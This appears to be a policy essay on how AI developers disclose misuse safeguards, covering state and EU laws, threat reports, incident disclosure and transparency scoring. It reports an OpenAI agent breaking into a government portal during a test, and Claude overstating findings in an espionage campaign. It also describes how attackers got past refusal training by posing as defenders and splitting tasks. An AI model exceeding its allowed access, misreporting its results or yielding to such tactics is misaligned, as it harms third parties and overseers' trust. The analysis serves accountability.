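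Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies in the accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. Outsiders can at least check whether a company names an auditor on time. The internal controls described for December concern models that unexpectedly access computer systems, so it is unclear how much attention biology will get.

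A company that breaks the accord could still face enforcement under older laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, is already investigating several AI developers. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had approved its safeguards when none had, the FTC might treat that as deception. The FTC would have a much harder case against a company that hired a lenient auditor and said nothing about it.

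### Telling the public and telling a regulator

Anyone can check a public report for mistakes, including rivals and independent researchers, but the developer has to leave out anything an attacker could use. A confidential filing can include that material, but only a few officials can check it for mistakes.

California requires both public disclosure and confidential reporting to the state. Developers publish their frameworks and their release reports. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries, incident reports and staff complaints are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual report on incidents, with the information anonymised and combined.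 That report could show that the industry had a bad year, but it could not support trust in any particular company because readers could not tell which companies had the incidents.

Confidential disclosure can support public trust if the regulator would probably notice inadequate safeguards and the public would then hear about them, because the regulator's silence is then evidence that the safeguards are adequate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks a developer's safeguards are equally likely to be adequate or inadequate, and that the regulator wrongly criticises adequate ones in public 5% of the time. If it publicly criticises inadequate ones only 10% of the time, its silence should raise the reader's confidence that the safeguards are adequate from 50% to about 51%. If it does so 70% of the time, silence should raise it to 76%. A regulator that doesn't read the reports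 it receives is clearly close to the 10% case.

By this standard, the Commission's confidential channel is more promising than California's. The Commission can question the developer and test the model, and customers would notice the consequences of its orders. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to test a model or demand the evidence behind a summary. Illinois may have a gap too. Under the engrossed bill, the state emergency agency and the attorney general can ask for the audit report, but the developer may redact their copy, so the auditor would know more than the officials who enforce the law.

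The federal government also gets private access to models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an order of June 2026 asks developers for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The scheme is voluntary and focused on cybersecurity. OpenAI's Chris Lehane responded to the order by calling for safety frameworks that "promote accountability and public trust" (Fortune, 2026). Private testing can promote accountability and public trust only if some result is made public. A regulator could state which of a developer's claims it had checked and whether it accepted each one, without publishing anything that would help an attacker.

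### What a false claim would cost

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion publishes a system card saying that classifiers screen every exchange about biology, but the classifiers have not been running on one of its services for business customers.

Under California's law, the attorney general would first have to show that the statement was materially false or misleading and concerned the management of catastrophic risk. That seems achievable if the model could give expert-level help with a weapon. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so the developer would reply that nobody knew about the fault. The case would probably depend on whether the statement was reasonable. The developer would have a good defence if it had tested every service the week before, but a weak one if it had never checked the business service.

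The attorney general might have a stronger case suing over the framework than over the statement. If the framework promised classifiers on all services, the developer has failed to comply with it, and the good-faith exemption would not apply because it covers only statements. Either way, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or less than 11 minutes of this developer's revenue. The law does not define how to count violations. If five system cards repeated the claim and a court counted each one, the maximum would be $5 million. Illinois' higher penalty for later violations could raise the maximum for the same five to $13 million.

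Under the EU AI Act, the outcome depends more on what the developer tells the Commission. If the Commission formally asks which services the classifiers cover and the developer repeats its claim, the Commission can fine it for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even if the developer was only negligent. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover, which here is $1.5 billion. The actual fine could be far smaller, since the Commission must weigh how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and the developer can challenge the decision in court. The Commission could also fine the developer for failing to reduce a systemic risk, regardless of what the developer had said.

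The difference affects deterrence. If delaying a release to fix the fault would cost $100 million, a $1 million penalty would not make the delay worthwhile even if discovery were certain. A $1.5 billion fine would make it worthwhile if the developer thought the chance of paying it was above about 7%. A court case would also expose internal documents and could frighten off customers, but these harms fall mainly on companies that get caught.

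Staff are most likely to expose a false claim. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a substantial danger or a breach of the law. It protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. The California Assembly removed contractors from an earlier version, so the law would not have protected the people chatting with Anthropic's unfiltered models. The law covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues, but it does not list outside evaluators, so it would not clearly help an OpenAI employee dismissed for speaking to one.

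### Burden, secrecy and paper compliance

Developers' first complaint is that these laws are burdensome. When Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, she objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. A vague duty can be expensive because lawyers will advise a company to document everything, and different rules in every state would add to the cost.

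The laws now avoid much of this burden. Small developers are exempt from most of the duties, and large ones can reuse their system cards. An annual audit seems very unlikely to cripple a company with over $500 million in revenue. The three states' rules are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. Da Costa's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* reports that OpenAI backed the Illinois bill, although an industry trade group opposed it.

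A stronger objection to requiring audits is the shortage of auditors. The California Assembly considered a version of SB 53 that delayed mandatory audits until 2030 so that the auditing industry could grow, but the final law does not require audits. Illinois will require them from 2028. If there are too few qualified firms by then, developers may hire whoever is available, and the resulting audits will be of little value to the public.

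Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, dealt with the supply of auditors. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that the public be able to report their misconduct. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify developers, and its original version gave certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over harm. That defence would have given companies a reason to seek certification without forcing them to. It might also have led the private bodies to compete for customers by being lenient, leaving anyone injured worse off. Neither bill had produced an audit requirement by July 2026, when Latham & Watkins (2026) found nothing in California law comparable to Illinois' annual audit.

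Developers fear that full disclosure would help attackers and rivals, while critics object to letting companies choose what to withhold. SB 53 offers a reasonable compromise on paper. A developer may redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers cannot check the stated reason against the redacted passage, but a court later could, which should discourage the most cynical redactions.

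The most serious criticism of these state laws is that they encourage compliance only on paper. They penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, so a company that promises less takes on less legal risk. A developer could face a penalty for a gap if it commits to screening every exchange, but a commitment to "appropriate measures" would be hard to break. Lawyers will notice this, and developers may then make public claims that are more accurate only because they are vaguer.

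Supporters can reply that a published framework is easy to compare with a rival's, and that a developer must justify any material change within 30 days. They can also point to the external audit in Illinois, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from transparency to verification. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, told the Daily Herald that governments build safeguards "so everyday people can trust that these technologies are safe." An audit would catch a company that ignored its own rules, but someone outside the company must be able to judge whether the safeguards are good enough to catch one that wrote weak rules. Of these five regimes, only the EU's gives a regulator that power.

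The existing duties may not last. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the White House has so far preferred what Trump calls "tremendous self-policing". The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." If Congress codified them and overrode state laws, the public could gain a national audit requirement or lose the Illinois requirement before the first audit took place.

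## Reporting misuse and failures after release

In most cases, California's law doesn't require developers to disclose a failed safeguard until the failure has hurt someone. Much of what the public knows about misuse of released models therefore comes from reports that developers chose to publish.

A developer's records of what people tried after release include methods that red teams, which have to guess what attackers will try, did not think of. But developers can report only what they notice, so one that never looked for misuse would have no cases to report and might seem the safest. Similarly, a developer that detects 80% of 100 serious cases and one that detects 8% of 1,000 would each have 80 cases to report, though the first missed 20 and the second missed 920.

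The most detailed accounts are threat reports, which describe malicious users whom a developer found and banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts over 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of harm between December 2025 and August 2026, and mentions that Google has published a tracker of attempts to copy models by distillation. Anthropic chose cases that were notable and novel, so they aren't a representative sample of all misuse.

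Each developer also sees only part of an attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different companies' models at different points. OpenAI's investigation of a Cambodian scam network began with a lead from WhatsApp, according to its report *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks by a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping its extent. The attackers had built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They used it to target about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of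 them.

The attackers chose each target. Claude then searched the target's systems for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. The attackers stepped in mainly to approve the next stage. To get past Claude's refusal training, they said they worked for a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests, and they split the attack into tasks that looked innocent on their own.

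Refusal training therefore failed to stop the attackers, though monitoring eventually detected them. Anthropic does not say how long they had been active before it noticed, so it is hard to judge how well the monitoring worked.

Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic named no victims and published no logs or technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, which other companies could have searched for in their own records. Its best-known figure is that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic says it based this on the pace, volume and pattern of the activity, but it does not show the calculation. In one of the report's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time in these examples is between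 about 1% and 14%, while Anthropic's overall estimate of the human share is 10% to 20%. Anthropic may have counted effort differently or included setup work, but readers cannot tell from the report.

A day after publishing its summary, Anthropic corrected a claim that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. At the peak, the AI made thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but outsiders could not have worked out the true rate from the evidence it published.

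Critics have complained about this kind of report more generally. The National (2026) quoted an X user who responded to Anthropic's September 2026 report by objecting that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat it uncritically. One anonymous post carries little authority, but the complaint fits the GTG-1002 report well. A sceptic could add that publicising a dramatic attack promotes both the model's power and the company's vigilance. But Anthropic also included some unflattering details in the GTG-1002 report. Claude invented passwords and overstated its findings, and the attackers relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools. OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier, that attackers were adding AI to old methods to move faster.

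Anthropic's later reporting is easier to check. For several of the cyber cases in its 2026 report, Anthropic lists web domains or names the malware. In a Russian espionage case, it also cites a July 2026 Microsoft report on the same method of attacking guests through hotel WiFi. Reports from two companies that see the same attack from different positions are much better evidence than a report from either one alone.

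### Five biology cases

The 2026 report also contains what Anthropic believes is the first public evidence from any company that people may have misused its platform for biological weapons development.

| Research | What happened |
|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | The classifier blocked the grant application; the platform that sent it began routing such requests to other companies' models |
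| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Safeguards on stronger models left the researcher with two weak ones, which gave mostly clerical help |
| How the smallpox family of viruses evades immunity | Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour, with no block |
| Venom molecules, for painkillers but also with paralytic targets | The classifier mostly did not intervene |
| Redesigned toxins for a national research programme | The classifier mostly did not intervene |

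Anthropic says the classifier worked as designed in the last two cases, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. Even the block in the first case only partly succeeded. The platform's operator returned within days of a ban, and Claude later helped edit write-ups of the chikungunya research, which now described the changes to the virus as a loss of function.

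These cases do not show that anyone tried to make a weapon. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. Some press coverage left out these distinctions. Anthropic had searched 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* described all 35 as potentially concerning. Anthropic had also said that laboratory evaluations provide evidence of capability, and CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* applied that remark to the cases.

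The 35 efforts can't be turned into a rate of misuse either, since Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts or conversations it searched. The search also covered state institutions, while Anthropic's classifiers are mainly meant to stop lone novices. None of the five cases involves a novice, which could mean that no novice tried, that the classifiers stopped them all at the first request, or that some succeeded unnoticed. Misuse is especially hard to detect when customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the developer does not keep their conversations. The chikungunya platform used a service with such an agreement to hide what its users were asking.

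Anthropic withheld many of the biological details and the names of the scientists, institutions and countries, partly to protect people who may be innocent. That is a good reason, but without this information the public cannot test Anthropic's interpretation, which supports the company's own argument for vetted access and for keeping customers' data. A government that received the findings could say publicly whether it agreed with them without naming anyone.

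### What a count of bans can mean

Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, 690,000 in the first half of 2025, and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025. Bans fell by about a third and then roughly doubled, but misuse may not have followed the same pattern. The table uses invented numbers to show three ways bans could double.

| What changed | Accounts breaking the rules | Share caught | Bans | Original kind of misuse missed |
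|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 40% | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| More misuse | 2 million | 40% | 800,000 | 1.2 million |
| Better detection | 1 million | 80% | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| Stricter rule | 2 million, half of them under the new rule | 40% | 800,000 | 600,000 |

The public would see the same 800,000 bans in the last three rows, although the amount of misuse that got through varies sixfold.

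The number of accounts is also a poor proxy for the number of people. One Iranian operation in Anthropic's 2026 report used accounts in 16 organisations, each with a single operator. The official reason for a ban doesn't always match the danger either. Anthropic banned the researchers in the venom and toxin cases for using Claude from unsupported regions, so a breakdown of bans by rule might not list them under biology. A narrower count would be more informative. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, a tiny fraction of all its bans in that time.

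Appeals reveal little about how often a company bans users by mistake. In late 2024, Anthropic overturned 1,500 bans after 36,000 appeals, or about 4%. But some people with a good case never appeal, and the company reviews its own decisions.

To make the counts useful, a developer could publish the number of active accounts, the number of exchanges it screened, and an estimate of how many people or groups were behind the banned accounts. It could also break the bans down by reason, say when its rules changed, and report how many harmful answers the banned users received before they were banned. Finally, it could run last year's detector on a sample of this year's traffic. If the old detector flagged the same share as it did last year, a rise in bans would probably be due to better detection or a stricter rule.

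An auditor could estimate how many bans are wrongful by reviewing a random sample of bans. Missed misuse is harder to sample. If one conversation in a million involved serious biological misuse, a reviewer would need to read about three million to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. The auditor could do less work by planting accounts that behave like attackers and measuring what share the developer bans.

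Another method compares two independent searches. If the first finds *n*₁ misusers, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* people appear in both, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the developer's monitoring finds 200 misusers, an outside investigation finds 100, and 50 are on both lists. The monitoring found half of the people on the outside list, so it probably found about half of all misusers, which puts the total at about 400. Together the searches found 250 people and missed about 150. The estimate is too low if the most careful misusers evade both searches, so developers should treat it as a minimum.

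### Flaws reported by outsiders and staff

Outsiders sometimes find failures that monitoring misses, such as the theft of a key to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic learned of through a tip. Public records of such failures are limited. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) found that the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports of harm but did not track vulnerabilities or near misses. A safeguard failure that hurts no one is a near miss, and the public could learn a lot from it. Unlike a bug bounty, a standing channel for flaw reports can accept anything an outsider notices, including a classifier that seems to be off. The developer should acknowledge each report and say when it will respond.

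Employees can disclose things that no outsider could find, such as a failure the company noticed and kept quiet about, or a check it decided not to run. Scripps News refers to a growing number of warnings from AI employees. A resignation over safety in general is some evidence that an insider is worried, but little evidence of whether a particular biology safeguard works. A statement that a named classifier was off during a particular month is much more useful, because a regulator or auditor can compare it with the records. Silence from employees supports a developer's claims only if they could have spoken without losing their jobs, and the recent dismissals at OpenAI have made at least some of its employees doubt that.

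### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In 2026, OpenAI took almost three months to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had broken into a government website. The agent did so while researching medical spending in an internal test, which OpenAI ran without the safeguards on its public models. No user had misused the agent, but a developer whose misuse safeguards failed would face the same choices about when to disclose the failure and whom to tell.

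Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent breaches the Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
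| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

The delay in the first 54 days was mostly a failure to detect the breach, which OpenAI found only when it reviewed billions of test and training runs. It spent the next 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Then it wrote to a mailbox for cybersecurity tips from the public.

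The portal stayed online and vulnerable while OpenAI checked the facts, and agency staff needed only a few days to confirm the problem once they had read the email. Checking first can prevent a false alarm, which wastes time and can embarrass everyone involved, but OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning in August saying it had found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later conceded that it is better to notify people even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email.

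Officials also wanted control over what was published. The agency's security chief told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without mutual consent. A staffer in that office had earlier emailed him, citing news reports that OpenAI would publish incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days. Information Age does not report who decides when an incident is ready, and if OpenAI does, the promise allows almost any delay. A deadline counted from the day an incident is discovered would leave less room for delay.

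### Coordinated disclosure of dangerous capabilities

A public mailbox is a bad place to report that a model can help design a pathogen. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O’Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate channel for such reports, based loosely on how the software industry handles security flaws. A finder, either an employee of the developer or an independent researcher, would send evidence to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would pass serious reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to respond, to give them as much time as possible before the public hears.

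Suppose a researcher discovers a way of prompting a public model that gets expert help with altering a virus. The coordinator would tell the developer, which could block the method, and other developers, which could test their own models for it. Health agencies could start on countermeasures. The chikungunya case shows why other developers need to be told, since a platform can get around one company's safeguards by sending refused requests elsewhere. Anthropic warned the affected companies voluntarily, but a less careful developer might not.

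To get companies to take part, Kolt and colleagues suggest giving developers their rivals' safety information only if they contribute their own. Governments would also receive commercially sensitive details that rivals would not see. Independent experts would receive the safety information too and advise both companies and governments, who would then not be the only ones judging how serious a report was.

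Both schemes depend on someone deciding what to report. Many experts interviewed by O'Brien and colleagues thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Companies afraid of penalties might then overwhelm the coordinator with trivial reports, while others might withhold reports they feared the law would not protect. The comparison with software is also imperfect because a vaccine takes far longer to produce than a patch. If defenders are allowed to keep a capability secret until they are ready for it, they may never tell the public.

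The coordinator could prevent this by publishing a short notice no later than a fixed date. The notice would include the developer's name, when it learned of the problem, when it acted, and whether anyone outside the company had verified the fix. This information would not help an attacker, and a developer that regularly took three months to respond would find it much harder to hide the delays.

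## How the quality of disclosure is scored

A developer can disclose something promptly and still omit the details a reader needs to judge it, so several outside groups grade what developers publish. Graders write criteria, such as whether a report gives the number of questions in a test, and collect evidence, mostly from public documents. Scorers then mark each criterion, and the graders combine the marks using weights. The company can usually object or supply more information.

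The weight given to each question can affect the total score as much as the marks for the answers. Suppose a company answers nine of ten questions about its training data and one of ten about its misuse safeguards, while a rival does the reverse. With equal weights, both score 50%, although only the rival has told the public much about its safeguards.

### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for reports of chemical and biological tests. The group that wrote it included people from GovAI, METR, SecureBio and Stanford, and consulted 23 experts, some of them at AI companies.

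| Category | Criteria | Example of what a report should give |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | 3 | A sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading of the test | 9 | The number of questions |
| Getting the model to perform | 3 | The safeguards active during the test |
| The model's results | 3 | A margin of error |
| Comparison with people or another baseline | 5 | The experts' qualifications and scores |
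| Interpretation | 5 | The results that would have changed the conclusion |

Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for tests graded by people and those for tests graded by software, so no single test has to meet them all. A report earns half a mark for meeting the "minimum" version of a criterion, and a full mark if it also gives all or most of the further details in the "full credit" version. For example, reporting the experts' average score earns half a mark for human performance, and the other half requires a margin of error and a reason for choosing that statistic.

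A developer can earn full marks without publishing dangerous details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. This gives readers a better reason to accept a redaction than the developer's word.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer that ran a poor test and described it fully could score highly. McCaslin and colleagues say nobody should use the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. The first version covers only benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that measure what a model can do. It does not cover red-teaming, so a report could earn full marks without including how long it took to break the model's safeguards.

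### Results for three published reports

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored three reports from spring 2025 against the standard they had helped write. For its best-documented test, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

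A developer that combined the best practices from all three reports would have at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria. None of the reports met the other seven. For example, none included a sample question, fully explained how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or stated what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

The missing sample questions are hard to excuse, because the developers' own industry body had recommended including them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (March 2025) proposed that reports include one question from each benchmark, with hazardous details removed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google belong to the Forum, and they published the three reports between April and June.

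Missing details can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio, which designed the test, ran a harder version in which the model had to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out.

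Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. But the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, so that comparison is biased in the model's favor.

### Marking one passage

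The summary of SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, shows how a report can lose marks. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions in April 2026 with OpenAI's biology filter switched off. It found that the model performed at or near the top of the models compared on its fixed question sets, "exceeding all expert human scores". The table applies three STREAM criteria to that passage alone.

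| Criterion | Needed for half a mark | What the passage gives | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the testers used, whether any was identical to the released model, and whether all safeguards were on | Two pre-release versions, filter off | 0 or 0.5 |
| Safeguards during the test | Which safeguards were active, and whether the testers tried to get past them | Filter off | 0 |
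| Human performance | A summary figure, such as the experts' average | The model beat the experts | 0 |

The first mark is debatable. One scorer might take "pre-release" to mean that OpenAI released neither version. Another might object that companies sometimes release a test version unchanged.

If SecureBio had added one sentence saying that one version was identical to the released model, that its refusal training was active, and that the testers had not tried any jailbreaks, the passage would have earned a full mark for the model version and half a mark for safeguards. To earn the other half, SecureBio would have to explain why the testers had not tried jailbreaks, perhaps because the model had answered every question.

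A real scorer would search the rest of SecureBio's report for the missing details before scoring it, but would not search OpenAI's system card. STREAM counts only what is in the document being scored, so that readers can find the evidence in one place.

### Scores for whole companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers much more than biology, scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators. Seven companies prepared their own reports for the index, and the index team compiled the evidence on the other six, including Anthropic. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

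The fall in the average partly reflects changes in method. The team rewrote many of the indicators for 2025, and in 2024 every scored company had submitted a report. But some companies also became less open. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing how much computing power and energy it used for training.

Several indicators cover misuse, including those on risk evaluations, monitoring and bug bounties. Companies often published risk evaluations but gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them, and only some let third parties test a model before release. 34 of the 100 indicators cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing, so a company could score well while disclosing little about its safeguards.

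The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, each choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas. The table shows the overall results and the two areas most relevant to misuse safeguards.

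| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | D− |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

Risk assessment includes tests of dangerous capabilities, uplift trials, outside testing and bug bounties. The experts found that no company had run an uplift trial on its flagship model covered by the index, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. A third area, current harms, includes whether a developer stops customers from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, as well as watermarking, privacy and military use.

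Because the six areas count equally, misuse has a limited effect on the overall grade. If every expert had given OpenAI an A for risk assessment, its total would have risen by less than 0.3 points, from a C to a C+.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores cover only what companies promise. They ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

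That assessment covers misuse safeguards under "risk treatment", where the median score was 21%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. The assessment came out two months before Anthropic replaced the policy that had earned the top score.

### Do scorers agree?

McCaslin and colleagues had five people try a late draft of STREAM on two reports, then clarified its wording. When Reed and colleagues scored the three published reports, two analysts usually worked separately before all three scorers settled disagreements together, in a few cases by majority vote. Their paper includes the final scores but not how often the analysts initially agreed. Under STREAM, developers are expected to report this kind of figure when people grade a model's answers.

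The Future of Life Institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, so an average of C+ could mean that everyone gave a C+ or that the grades ranged from B+ to D+. A very small difference in score can also change the letter grade. OpenAI scored 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. Its overall grade would have changed if about three experts had marked it one step higher in a single area, even if all seven had graded that area. The institute's table and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) give OpenAI a C, but the institute's text gives it a C+.

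Stelling and colleagues make their scores easier to check. They publish all 780, each with the passage it is based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Readers can see why a company received a score, even if they disagree with it.

### Do the indices agree with one another?

The Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index agree on some companies. Anthropic outscored OpenAI in both, and xAI and Mistral did badly in both. But OpenAI ranked below Google in the Transparency Index and above it in the AI Safety Index, including in the edition published the same month. DeepSeek was in the middle group for transparency but failed on safety. These disagreements are understandable because the Transparency Index gives points for disclosing things like training data, while the AI Safety Index grades conduct more broadly.

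Agreement between indices can also be weaker evidence than it looks. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for grading safety frameworks from SaferAI, the nonprofit behind Stelling and colleagues' assessment, and drew on SaferAI's evidence. Both assessments ranked Anthropic first, but a mistake in the shared evidence could have affected both results. Even with this overlap, Anthropic got 34% from one and a B− from the other, so neither score means much without its scale.

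### Does better disclosure go with stronger safeguards?

Anthropic's biology classifiers were off for its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. During that period Anthropic ranked first in Stelling and colleagues' assessment and in the December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index. The July edition, which used evidence gathered before Anthropic disclosed the fault, ranked it first again. The graders had no way of knowing about the fault, so their scores gave no evidence about whether the classifiers were working.

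The scores might still predict the strength of safeguards in general. FAR.AI's jailbreak tests offer a rough check on this for four companies. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were the most expensive to jailbreak, Google's was much cheaper and xAI's was the cheapest. The overall order in the AI Safety Index fits these results, but a random order of four companies would fit them one time in twelve, so this is weak evidence at best. The risk assessment grades fit less well, because Google received the same C+ as Anthropic and OpenAI. The Transparency Index fits even worse, because it puts Google above OpenAI.

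A high score on the index does not mean that a developer can control misuse of its model. IBM has the top score, 95, but it publishes its flagship model's weights and so cannot control private copies. The model may be too weak for this to matter much, but the score does not measure that. A developer can also miss points for safeguards it does have. Anthropic runs bug bounties but did not earn that point because it had disclosed too little about them.

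The Future of Life Institute admits that it can struggle to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. News readers may never see these caveats. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025), for example, presents the December edition as a finding about what companies do.

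A high disclosure score is still useful because it means outsiders can more easily find a developer's mistakes. Anyone who knows which version of a virology test OpenAI used can rerun the test with the harder version, as SecureBio did. But disclosure only helps in this way if somebody does the checking. It helps most with capability tests, because outsiders can often repeat those but cannot repeat a developer's check that its classifiers are running.

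### Do developers write to the criteria?

Developers respond to being scored. In 2024, the Transparency Index began asking companies to submit reports, which revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepare their own reports and engage more with the Index team score considerably higher. They suggest that five members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic and OpenAI, scored in the middle because they want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one.

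Writing to the criteria is welcome if it leads a company to publish facts it would otherwise have withheld, but it is a problem if the company can earn the mark without having done anything well. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent superficial compliance by replacing vague questions with specific ones, such as whether anyone had independently reviewed the answers to a test. They also wanted to avoid burdening safety teams. They found that a few sentences are enough to meet many of the criteria, but a developer with poor safeguards can write those sentences as easily as one with good safeguards.

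Some indicators give companies credit for cooperating with the graders. The AI Safety Index counts whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could have good reasons to decline either request, and doing what was asked has little to do with whether its biology classifier works.

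### How developers have responded

Reed and colleagues sent their provisional marks to the companies' safety teams and invited objections. The Transparency Index team also works with companies to clarify their practices. Some developers use these opportunities more than others. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five companies had answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time. In 2026, five of nine answered, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but xAI, which had answered previously, did not.

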